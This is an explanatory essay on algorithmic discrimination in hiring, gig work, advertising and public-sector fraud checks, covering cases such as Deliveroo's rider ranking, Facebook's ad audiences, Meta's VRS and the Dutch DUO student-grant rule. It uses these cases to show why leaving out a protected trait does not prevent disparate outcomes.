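Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate technology from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from other people in the pymetrics database by how they played. The model then recommended applicants who played like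 the employees.

These models did not use names, colleges or employment gaps, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. But combining jobs can hide disparities. If the model for one job recommends 30% of Black and 60% of White applicants, and the model for another does the reverse, the combined rates can be equal even though both models fail the four-fifths test.

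Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

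About 60% of applicants had no race on record, which left many positions with too few people to test. The study also does not identify which features of play acted as proxies or establish whether the games predict job performance. An employer could still try to justify its model at the second step of the disparate-impact test. But leaving out the résumé and its familiar proxies did not prevent racial disparities.

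When employers share a supplier, this also affects people who apply to several of them. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for any other job they applied for through it in that time. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. A filter for employment gaps could have a similar effect even without a shared supplier, because applicants take the same work history to every employer that uses such a filter.

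## Availability for work and the Deliveroo ranking in Italy

Employers also ask applicants when they can work. A shop that needs weekend staff has an obvious reason to ask, but the answers correlate with several protected traits. Observant Jews do not work from sunset on Friday to nightfall on Saturday, and many Muslims attend a communal prayer early on Friday afternoon. Many people with kidney failure spend about four hours on dialysis three times a week. Caring duties, which interrupt more women's careers than men's, also make women more likely to have to turn down evening work or short-notice shifts.

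Screening applicants by availability can exclude a whole group even if their answers are weak evidence of who belongs to it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 20 of them keep the Saturday Sabbath. All 20 say they cannot work on Saturdays, and so do 98 of the other 980, for reasons such as sport or a second job. Only 17% of these 118 people keep the Sabbath, so the answer is a poor guide to religion. But an employer that rejects all 118 excludes every Sabbath keeper and only 10% of the other applicants. An auditor looking for inputs that reveal religion could easily miss the availability question.

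### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

In Italy, the food-delivery company Deliveroo used riders' past attendance and availability to decide who could book shifts first. Three Bologna unions belonging to the CGIL confederation sued in December 2019. In an order dated 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna held that the booking system was discriminatory.

Every Monday, riders could book sessions for the following week, but the company let them into the calendar at three different times.

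| Booking opened at | Riders admitted | Weekly hours available, by one rider's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best statistics | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | The remaining 60% | 1 or 2 |

The estimates come from Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions and had been in all three groups. Deliveroo's witness agreed that riders in the first group had more sessions to choose from.

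A rider's group depended on two measures, which Deliveroo calculated over 14 days of work. The reliability measure fell when a rider booked a session and did not attend. To attend, the rider had to log in from inside the delivery zone within the first 15 minutes. The participation measure counted how often the rider was available at peak times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated these measures.

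Deliveroo said riders could cancel without penalty until a session began, but its website warned that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower a rider's statistics, because the day would count among the 14. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and lowered his participation score, which moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost most of the hours he could book as a result. The judge concluded that a late cancellation could lower at least the participation score.

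A rider who fell into the last group may have struggled to move back up, because other riders had first choice of the weekend evenings that counted towards participation.

The participation measure could also have disadvantaged riders who keep the Sabbath, although the unions did not raise this. In December the sun sets in Bologna before 5 p.m., so such a rider would miss Friday's peak but could work on Saturday and Sunday evenings. In late June it sets at about 9 p.m., so the Sabbath overlaps part of Friday's peak and nearly all of Saturday's. A rider who kept the same habits all year could therefore drop to a lower group every summer.

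### Why ignoring the reason was discriminatory

Deliveroo said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider missed a session. This is close to fairness through unawareness, since the company relied on its ignorance to show that it treated everyone alike. Judge Chiara Zompì found that this ignorance, which the unions called "blindness", made the system potentially discriminatory. A rider who skipped a session for a trivial reason lost the same points as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. She wrote that treating different situations alike in this way is typical of indirect discrimination.

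Deliveroo's witness weakened its defence by testifying that the company did consider the reason for a missed session when an accident had stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts or when its technology had failed. In those cases, it used a program that could simulate attendance, so the rider's statistics did not suffer. The judge concluded that the platform could take off its "blindfold" when it wanted to, and had deliberately kept it on in all other cases. Deliveroo may not have known which riders were ill or on strike, but it knew that its statistics counted their absences like any others.

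The formal finding concerns riders who strike. Italian law protects "personal beliefs", and Italy's highest court had already ruled that these include trade-union affiliation. The judge added that the same reasoning applied to illness, disability and child care.

The strike was the easiest case to prove because striking means missing work. Deliveroo suggested that riders could strike by logging in and delivering no orders, but they would have had to travel to the delivery zone to log in. If they had cancelled in advance, the company could have replaced them and the strike would have had no effect. The ranking's effect on people with disabilities is less certain because it depends on how often they miss sessions, and the judge cited no figures on this.

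### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The Italian law that the judge applied implements EU Directive 2000/78, which covers discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Other directives cover race and sex. Under Directive 2000/78, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

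This test, like the three-step US test, does not require intent. But a US worker has to prove an actual disparate impact, while the unions in Bologna only had to present facts from which the judge could presume a disadvantage. A US worker must also prove that a less harmful alternative exists, whereas a European employer must prove that its method was necessary.

Deliveroo did not meet that burden. It argued that tracking missed sessions was legitimate because riders were self-employed, but the judge found this too abstract to count as proof. The company might have had a stronger argument that an absent rider leaves customers waiting, whatever the reason for the absence. It would still have had to explain why it could make exceptions for accidents but not for illness.

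The judge objected that riders could not justify a late cancellation or an absence by proving a legally protected reason, not that the ranking rewarded early cancellation. A ranking that accepted such reasons might have been lawful, but riders would then have had to tell the company about their illnesses or strikes, and it could have misused that information. Deliveroo had avoided this problem by ending ranked booking on 2 November 2020, shortly before the ruling.

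The judge ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision on its website. In a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, the company said the ruling concerned a "historic optional booking model". The judge had already rejected the argument that booking was optional. Riders could log in without a booking only if a session still had room, and Prisco said he had never found a session with room.

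Barbera (2021), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione*, asks whether the discrimination was indirect. The answer matters because a legitimate aim is a general defence only to indirect discrimination. European courts treat refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A missed session is not tied to striking in that way, because riders also miss sessions when they oversleep. The judge's classification of the discrimination as indirect therefore seems better, at least for a score that nobody designed to punish strikers. The unions said that Deliveroo introduced the ranking when riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018, but the judge did not rely on this.

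Italian law protects self-employed delivery riders from discrimination, so the court did not have to decide whether Deliveroo's riders were employees. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) suggests that discrimination law could therefore be more effective for workers whose employment status is disputed. The same unions brought another case against Deliveroo before the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) about a collective agreement with another union, not the ranking.

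### California's rule on screening by schedule

In California, employers may not ask about availability to find out an applicant's religion, disability or medical condition, and they must make clear that applicants need not disclose scheduling limits that arise from any of these. When the state adopted the rule in 2020, one commenter objected that such questions were already unlawful. The California Fair Employment and Housing Council replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2020) that the regulators had often seen them anyway.

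A separate provision covers software. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) applies to online application technology that "limits, screens out, ranks, or prioritizes applicants based on their schedule". If the practice has an adverse impact based on religion, disability or a medical condition, it is unlawful unless it meets two conditions:

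- It must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- The technology must include a mechanism for the applicant to request an accommodation, meaning an adjustment such as a different shift.

Even an employer that can prove it needs Saturday staff would therefore break the rule if its online form rejected Sabbath keepers without letting them request an accommodation.

Weintraub Tobin's *Are You Asking Applicants When They Can't Work?* quotes the 2020 version, which covered only technology that "limits or screens out" applicants. The amended rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*. They add ranking, so they also cover tools that reject nobody but rank some applicants so low that no jobs are left for them, much as happened to Deliveroo's last group. But California's definition of an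 employee excludes independent contractors, so a self-employed rider might not be able to use the rule.

The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait, but they don't specify how strong the correlation must be. In the Saturday example, the correlation between keeping the Sabbath and answering no is about 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. A court might not consider that close, even though the employer rejected every Sabbath keeper. The scheduling rule avoids this problem because it depends on adverse impact, not on whether availability meets the definition of a proxy.

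However, the scheduling rule does not mention sex. A mother who answers the question truthfully still has to disclose that she cannot work evenings because of her children. If the employer then screens her out, she would have to rely on California's general rule against selection practices with an unjustified adverse impact.

California also gives employers a reason to look for hidden proxies. Whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim, as are the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. Employers must keep the data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). This gives rejected applicants a better chance of obtaining evidence.

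### The pay gap among Uber drivers

An unequal result does not always come from a proxy. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021, *Review of Economic Studies*) examined the earnings of more than a million US Uber drivers and found that women earned roughly 7% less an hour than men. Some people had expected this kind of work to favour women, because Uber's pay formula does not use a driver's sex and drivers choose their own hours.

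Three factors accounted for the whole gap. Drivers earned more as they gained experience on the platform, and men had more of it. Men and women drove in different places, mostly because of where they lived and to a lesser extent because of safety. Men also drove faster.

Preferences for particular hours did not explain the gap. Availability could still contribute through experience, because someone who can drive only 10 hours a week needs four weeks to gain as much experience as someone who drives 40 hours in one.

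The within-group comparison that can test a ZIP code can also test a factor such as speed. Suppose a company pays $1 a mile, and one woman covers 20 paid miles in an hour while another covers 21.4. The second woman earns 7% more because she covers more miles, and she would earn more even if all drivers were women. Speed is therefore not a proxy for sex in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, and neither is experience. If women avoid well-paid areas because they are at greater risk there, location is not a proxy for sex either, but their lower pay results from a danger that men face less often.

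Deliveroo's reliability measure is a more mixed case, because riders missed sessions for different reasons. Among riders who were healthy and not on strike, missing a session may well have been a sign of carelessness. But a striker's absence was weak evidence of whether that rider would turn up on an ordinary day. For riders with a recurring illness, the measure could predict absences accurately, but it would then be at least partly a proxy for disability, as a gap in a work history can be.

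Where the law on disparate impact or indirect discrimination covers drivers, a company could have to justify a pay gap like Uber's even if its pay formula contains no proxy for sex. To close the gap with no proxy to remove, the company would have to change what it pays for, for example by paying more for time and less for distance.

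## Facebook's ad audiences and the limits of leaving the trait out

People can apply for a job or a flat only if they hear about it, and many now hear about it from an ad that an algorithm picked for them. From 2019 to 2022, Facebook had two versions of a tool for choosing who could see an ad, and only one could use people's sex, age and ZIP code. Outside researchers compared the two versions in a rare large-scale test of fairness through unawareness.

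Unawareness requires that f(x, a) = f(x, a′), where f is the decision, x is the permitted inputs, and a and a′ are any two values of the trait. It does not restrict how results differ between groups.

### The same lists, with and without the trait

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool started from a list of people that an advertiser supplied, such as its customers, and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing ads. To settle the case, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to change the tool for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code, but it could still use people's online activity, country, region, profession and field of study.

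In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues drew up lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which give each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They used each list to build both a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, then showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine.

When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the Lookalike audience and 91.2% of those who saw it through the Special Ad audience. With a list of men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The results for age were just as close. With a list of 18- to 24-year-olds, the average age was about 22 for both audiences.

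Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach. They measured how much the estimate for an audience fell when they excluded a separate list of 900,000 White voters, then one of 900,000 Black voters. From these drops they calculated what share of each group the audience contained. They tested political affiliation the same way.

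| Voters on the original list | Voters tested | Share in Lookalike audience | Share in Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black | White | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| White | Black | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| White | White | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democrats | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Democrats | Republicans | 31.8% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Republicans | Republicans | 50.0% | 47.0% |

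When the source was a list of Black voters, a Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a White voter to be in the Lookalike audience and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists of each race, they found slightly less skew in the Special Ad audiences, so the higher figure does not show that removing the inputs made the skew worse. The results for race are less certain than those for sex because most people in each audience were not on the North Carolina lists.

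The researchers then imitated an employer who wants applicants similar to its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook staff e-mail address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. When they ran a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people who saw it were men, and 48% were men aged 25 to 34. For an audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 54% and 15%. An employer could have used the tool to avoid discrimination and still advertised mostly to young men.

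Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the result to redundant encoding, meaning that what people do online carries enough information about their sex and age to replace the deleted fields. This was almost unavoidable because the tool had to find people who resembled a list. When the list was mostly male, many of the habits its members shared were more common among men. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement.

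A later Justice Department allegation complicates this explanation. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Facebook had let its algorithm consider race, religion and sex when it looked for similar users. The announcement treats the Lookalike and Special Ad tools as one, so it is unclear whether the allegation covers the version that was supposed to ignore such traits. Facebook's parent company, Meta, denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegation. If it is true of Special Ad Audiences, the tool was not a clean test of unawareness. The researchers could see only the tool's results, so they could not check its stated inputs.

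### The 2022 settlement and Meta's new system

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. The *Settlement Agreement* (Department of Justice, 2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that Meta had also chosen to withdraw the tool for job and credit ads.

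The settlement also covered a later step, in which Meta's software decides which members of an audience see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues had targeted two job ads at the audience built from random phone numbers. Women made up 72% of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs.

To correct such skews, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS). While an ad is running, VRS measures each group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appears on someone's screen. It compares this with the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days:

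variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

If men and women each make up 50% of an ad's eligible audience, but women receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To reduce the variance, Meta's system changes how much it bids to show the ad to particular users. Under the targets in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex and for 81.0% when measured by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

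VRS goes beyond unawareness by checking the results by sex and race. However, Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that the system never receives an individual user's sex or race, only group totals and limited information about each user. It can steer an ad towards women only if that information helps indicate who is a woman. The remedy therefore relies on redundant encoding, which also kept the Special Ad audiences skewed.

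A mathematical result supports this. Suppose a model cannot see the trait but its predictions must follow the same distribution in both groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, build on a proof that the most accurate such model implicitly infers the trait. It does so through the quantity

Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x) ÷ p₁ − P(group 2 | x) ÷ p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are equal in size and someone's other data imply an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, then Δ = 0.8 ÷ 0.5 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. A model that must produce equal results without seeing the trait therefore has a reason to reconstruct it.

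Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested whether VRS works. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, none of them really about housing, and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switches VRS on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline by averaging the ads that ran with VRS, which makes those ads look closer to the target. The audience share for a hair-product ad doesn't depend on that baseline, and it fell from 60–65% Black without VRS to 43–44% with it.

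Meta extended VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. Meta had accepted no binding targets for job or credit ads.

VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average, and advertisers paid 12.0% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people saw it in both of the groups being compared. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) calls this "leveling down". The settlement allowed it because it set no minimum for how many people an ad must reach. The variance measure also counts impressions rather than people, so if 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero.

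The settlement also counted every ad above a minimum size equally. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta met the 81% target for race by exempting the largest 19% of ads, about 79% of impressions would go uncorrected. They do not say that Meta did this, but the outside reviewer's routine check would not have revealed it.

The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026, along with Meta's obligation under the agreement to run VRS. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, last updated in May 2026, still bars lookalike audiences and targeting by sex or ZIP code for housing, job and financial ads. These rules limit the audience an advertiser can request, but they don't determine who in that audience sees the ad. They also don't cover education ads. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging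 that its system steered for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users and public colleges' ads towards White users, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

### How another input absorbs the trait's effect

A little algebra explains why deleting a trait leaves part of its effect behind. Let Y be the outcome a model predicts, X a permitted input and A the trait. Leaving out constants, suppose that

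Y = βX + γA + ε and A = δX + u,

where ε and u are unrelated to X. Here β is the effect of X among people with the same trait, γ is the effect of the trait, and δ measures how strongly X predicts the trait. Substituting for A gives

Y = (β + γδ)X + (γu + ε).

Since γu + ε is unrelated to X, a model fitted without A gives X the coefficient β + γδ. The term γδ, which economists call omitted-variable bias, is the part of the trait's effect included in X's coefficient.

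Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings of its staff. Each year of experience adds 2 points to a rating, and managers give men 10 points more than women for the same work. Half the staff are new and half have ten years' experience. Men make up 25% of the new staff and 75% of the experienced staff, so their share rises by 0.05 per year of experience. Without sex as an input, the model adds 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5 points for each year of experience. The extra half point comes from the managers' favouritism towards men.

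| Predicted rating | Sex included | Sex deleted | Sex included, then held at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no experience | 50 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Man, no experience | 60 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Woman, ten years | 70 | 77.5 | 75 |
| Man, ten years | 80 | 77.5 | 75 |
| Gap between average man and average woman | 20 | 12.5 | 10 |

Deleting sex reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.5, but 2.5 of the 10 points that came from favouritism remain.

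The last column of the table shows a remedy that Pope and Sydnor describe in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They estimate the model with the trait included, so that X receives only its own coefficient, β. Then they predict with the trait held at one value for everyone, such as the population average. That average is 0.5 in the example, so everyone's prediction is 50 + 2X + 10 × 0.5. The remaining gap of 10 points comes entirely from experience. Applied to Facebook's tool, the method would weigh an online habit by how well it distinguishes an advertiser's customers from other people of the same sex and age.

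The method leaves the remaining 10 points in place, even if women have less experience because the firm used to reject them. It also works best when the trait has the same effect on everyone's rating. If managers gave women less credit for each year of experience, β would differ by sex, and the employer would have to decide which one to use. Estimating the model also requires recording the trait, which organisations that rely on unawareness often want to avoid.

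### Why some researchers want models to see the trait

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that fairness means treating similar people similarly. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write the condition as follows. For any two people i and j,

distance between decisions for i and j ≤ λ × distance between i and j,

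where λ is a positive constant. Judging how similar two people are may require knowing their groups. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, one group steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance. A firm that ignores the groups and recruits from finance will get the weaker students of the first group.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, given a measure of distance, a standard optimisation method can find the most useful decision rule that meets the condition. They also showed that the rule guarantees roughly equal results across groups only if the groups are close on that measure. The proofs take the measure as given, so people who disagree about which applicants are similar will disagree about which rule is fair.

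Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that a college that wants to admit more Black students should not hide race from its prediction model. However many Black students the college decides to admit, it does best by choosing those with the highest predicted performance, and a model that uses race ranks them at least as accurately as one that does not. A college that cares about equality should therefore use the same model as one that cares only about grades, but set a different cut-off for each group. In data on US students who were in eighth grade in 1988, a model that used race allowed a college to admit more Black students without lowering average grades, because the race-blind model had ranked Black students less accurately.

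This argument holds only if the target is sound and the college may use different cut-offs. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the model was predicting managers' prejudiced choices, so restoring the group label would have excluded all of group B. A US college could not lawfully use separate racial cut-offs, because the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The theorem shows what a college loses by hiding race when it is free to correct for the results, and few US institutions now have that freedom.

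Gillis (2022) uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that regulators can prevent discrimination by controlling what goes into a model. *The Input Fallacy* compares the predictions of different models using data on Boston mortgage applicants, with simulated defaults. Removing race had little effect on the racial gap in predicted risk because the remaining data could largely make up for its absence, and removing obvious proxies was not a reliable solution either. Gillis proposes that regulators instead run a lender's model on a test population and examine the prices different groups would pay. Her simulation shows that deleting inputs can fail, but not how often it does, since other data sets may contain weaker substitutes for race. Regulators who followed her proposal would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, which a ban on inputs does not require.

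### Hiding criminal records from employers

Hiding one fact can also make people rely more on another. Many US states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, though they can usually ask later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied whether the applicant's name sounded Black or White and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record. Before the laws, White applicants to these employers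 received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, White applicants received 43% more.

The omitted-variable algebra applies here too, with the criminal record as the missing variable and the name as the input that picks up its effect. Agan and Starr think employers used applicants' apparent race to guess who had a record, and overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. The laws hid the record but left the racial cue visible, so the experiment does not test unawareness directly. Hiding names on the application form as well would have made this guess harder.

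Later evidence on employment is mixed. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that ban-the-box laws lowered the employment rate of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser (2024), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study had recorded the laws. They found a similar effect in the study's main survey but no clear effect in a much larger one. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws made people with convictions about 30% more likely to hold a public-sector job, and found no evidence that they harmed young minority men.

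Both results could be right if the effect depends on the employer. Agan and Starr studied callbacks, mostly from private firms, while Craigie studied public employers, which may have stricter hiring procedures. Agan and Starr's experiment is good evidence that employers used race in place of the missing information. It remains uncertain whether this reduced Black men's employment overall.

### The case for leaving the trait out

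Leaving the trait out prevents the most direct kind of discrimination. In the managers' ratings example, deleting the sex variable removed 7.5 of the 10 points that came from favouritism, and no man received a higher prediction than a woman with the same experience.

It is also easy to check that a model leaves the trait out. An inspector with access to the model can read its list of inputs in an afternoon, whereas a test of outcomes requires data on the trait, enough cases and an agreed measure of fairness. Facebook's advertisers did not have that access, so they could not have verified which inputs the Special Ad tool used.

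Privacy is another reason to leave the trait out, since a firm that never records its customers' religion cannot leak or misuse that record. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that EU data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religious beliefs and political opinions, and that many people prefer not to disclose them. Deleting a field protects people less if the firm's other data still reveal the trait.

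The law may also leave an organisation little choice. Most US lenders, for example, are not allowed to ask about race. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The legal status of Pope and Sydnor's method is less certain, because it uses the trait to estimate the model but then gives everyone the same value for that trait.

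Many of these advantages remain if an organisation keeps the trait out of its decisions but holds it separately for testing, or lets an outside body do so.

Deleting the trait is enough to remove its effect on predictions only when the term γδ is close to zero. This happens when either the trait adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known, or the other inputs reveal almost nothing about the trait. Anonymous marking of a mathematics exam comes close to the second case, since a page of typed equations gives few clues to a student's sex or religion. Facebook's tool was at the opposite extreme because it could draw on a detailed record of each user's online activity. Even when γδ is zero, a permitted input can exclude a group by itself. For example, a requirement to work on Saturdays excludes people who keep the Sabbath.

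## Dutch student-grant checks and how an unknown proxy was found

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a simple rule with three ordinary inputs to decide whose grants to check. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who claimed it while living at home. The rule did not use students' origins, which DUO did not record. But it labelled students with a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe) as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

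### Three inputs and a score

The inputs were a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally received more points. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on how long they had lived away from home and on the ages in official records. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, and 80 or more as very high.

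| Student (no adjustment) | Points | Factor | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lower vocational, 500 metres from parents | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | Very high |
| Aged 19, higher vocational, 7 km | 65 | 1.1 | 72 | High |
| Aged 19, university, 7 km | 65 | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |
| Aged 22, university, 100 km | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | Very low |

DUO's staff then chose students from the list for a home visit. If the visit suggested that a student did not live at the address, DUO could reclaim the extra grant and impose a fine.

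In 2023, the education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the agency had developed the rule in pilots with municipalities and welfare-fraud investigators. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the risk factors rested on "experience and common sense", according to DataGuidance. Part of the reasoning was presumably that students have less need of a room close to their parents' home.

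DUO had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which made it possible to test the rule. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, reports that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher professional education and at university. Yet Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, a non-profit organisation's audit of the rule, had called the rule simple and effective. Both findings could be right if distance accounted for most of the rule's success. The other two inputs would then have done harm for little benefit.

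In 2024 the government admitted to the Tweede Kamer that type of education was an unjustified criterion, but added that it is not a protected ground under Dutch equal-treatment law. Amnesty International argues in *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) that penalising vocational students was also discrimination by socio-economic status, whatever the students' origin.

### How the effect came to light

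DUO could not see the effect in its files because they contained no data on migration background. Lawyers for the accused students could notice it more easily because they met their clients. In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations published figures from 32 of these lawyers. By the lawyers' own assessment, 367 of the 376 students (97.6%) they had represented against DUO over ten years had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers may differ from other students, so this figure could not be used to measure the bias in the rule or find its source. But it was high enough to need explaining, and the minister immediately replaced the rule with random checks. According to Amnesty International, DUO had failed to investigate earlier warnings properly, including some from its own employees.

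The consultancy PwC had no data on students' origins, so it looked at neighbourhoods. It concluded that DUO had probably checked students in areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk scores could explain. DUO then obtained counts of grant recipients by country of birth and origin from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which rounds its counts to the nearest ten and withholds results for groups smaller than ten.

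Algorithm Audit's follow-up study used these counts and found the twofold difference in high-risk labels. The gap widened when staff reviewed the list. They chose students with a non-European background for home visits about six times as often as students of Dutch origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that staff looked at students' social media and at who else lived at their address.

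The minister said the research had found no sign that individual officials were deliberately biased, and suggested that their written instructions, which exempted student houses from home visits, might be partly responsible. If students of Dutch origin more often live in student houses, the exemption was a second hidden proxy, in the part of the process that people carried out.

Holstege and colleagues show how the first one worked. Vocational students, and students living within 10 km of their parents, were more likely than others to have a non-European background. Age alone favoured students with such a background, because they were overrepresented among those over 22 and the rule gave older students fewer points. But a test of age alone would have missed that they were also strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents, a group that received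 some of the highest scores.

### Repayments and new checks

In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. That October, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use its evidence against one student because it had selected the student in a discriminatory way. Two weeks later the minister decided to cancel all fines and repayment demands that had resulted from the rule between 2012 and June 2023, for about 10,000 students. He expected this to cost just over €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because DUO has no evidence against them without the home visits.

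In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the harm that DUO's decisions caused. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out the compensation.

| Students | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit but no penalty | 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
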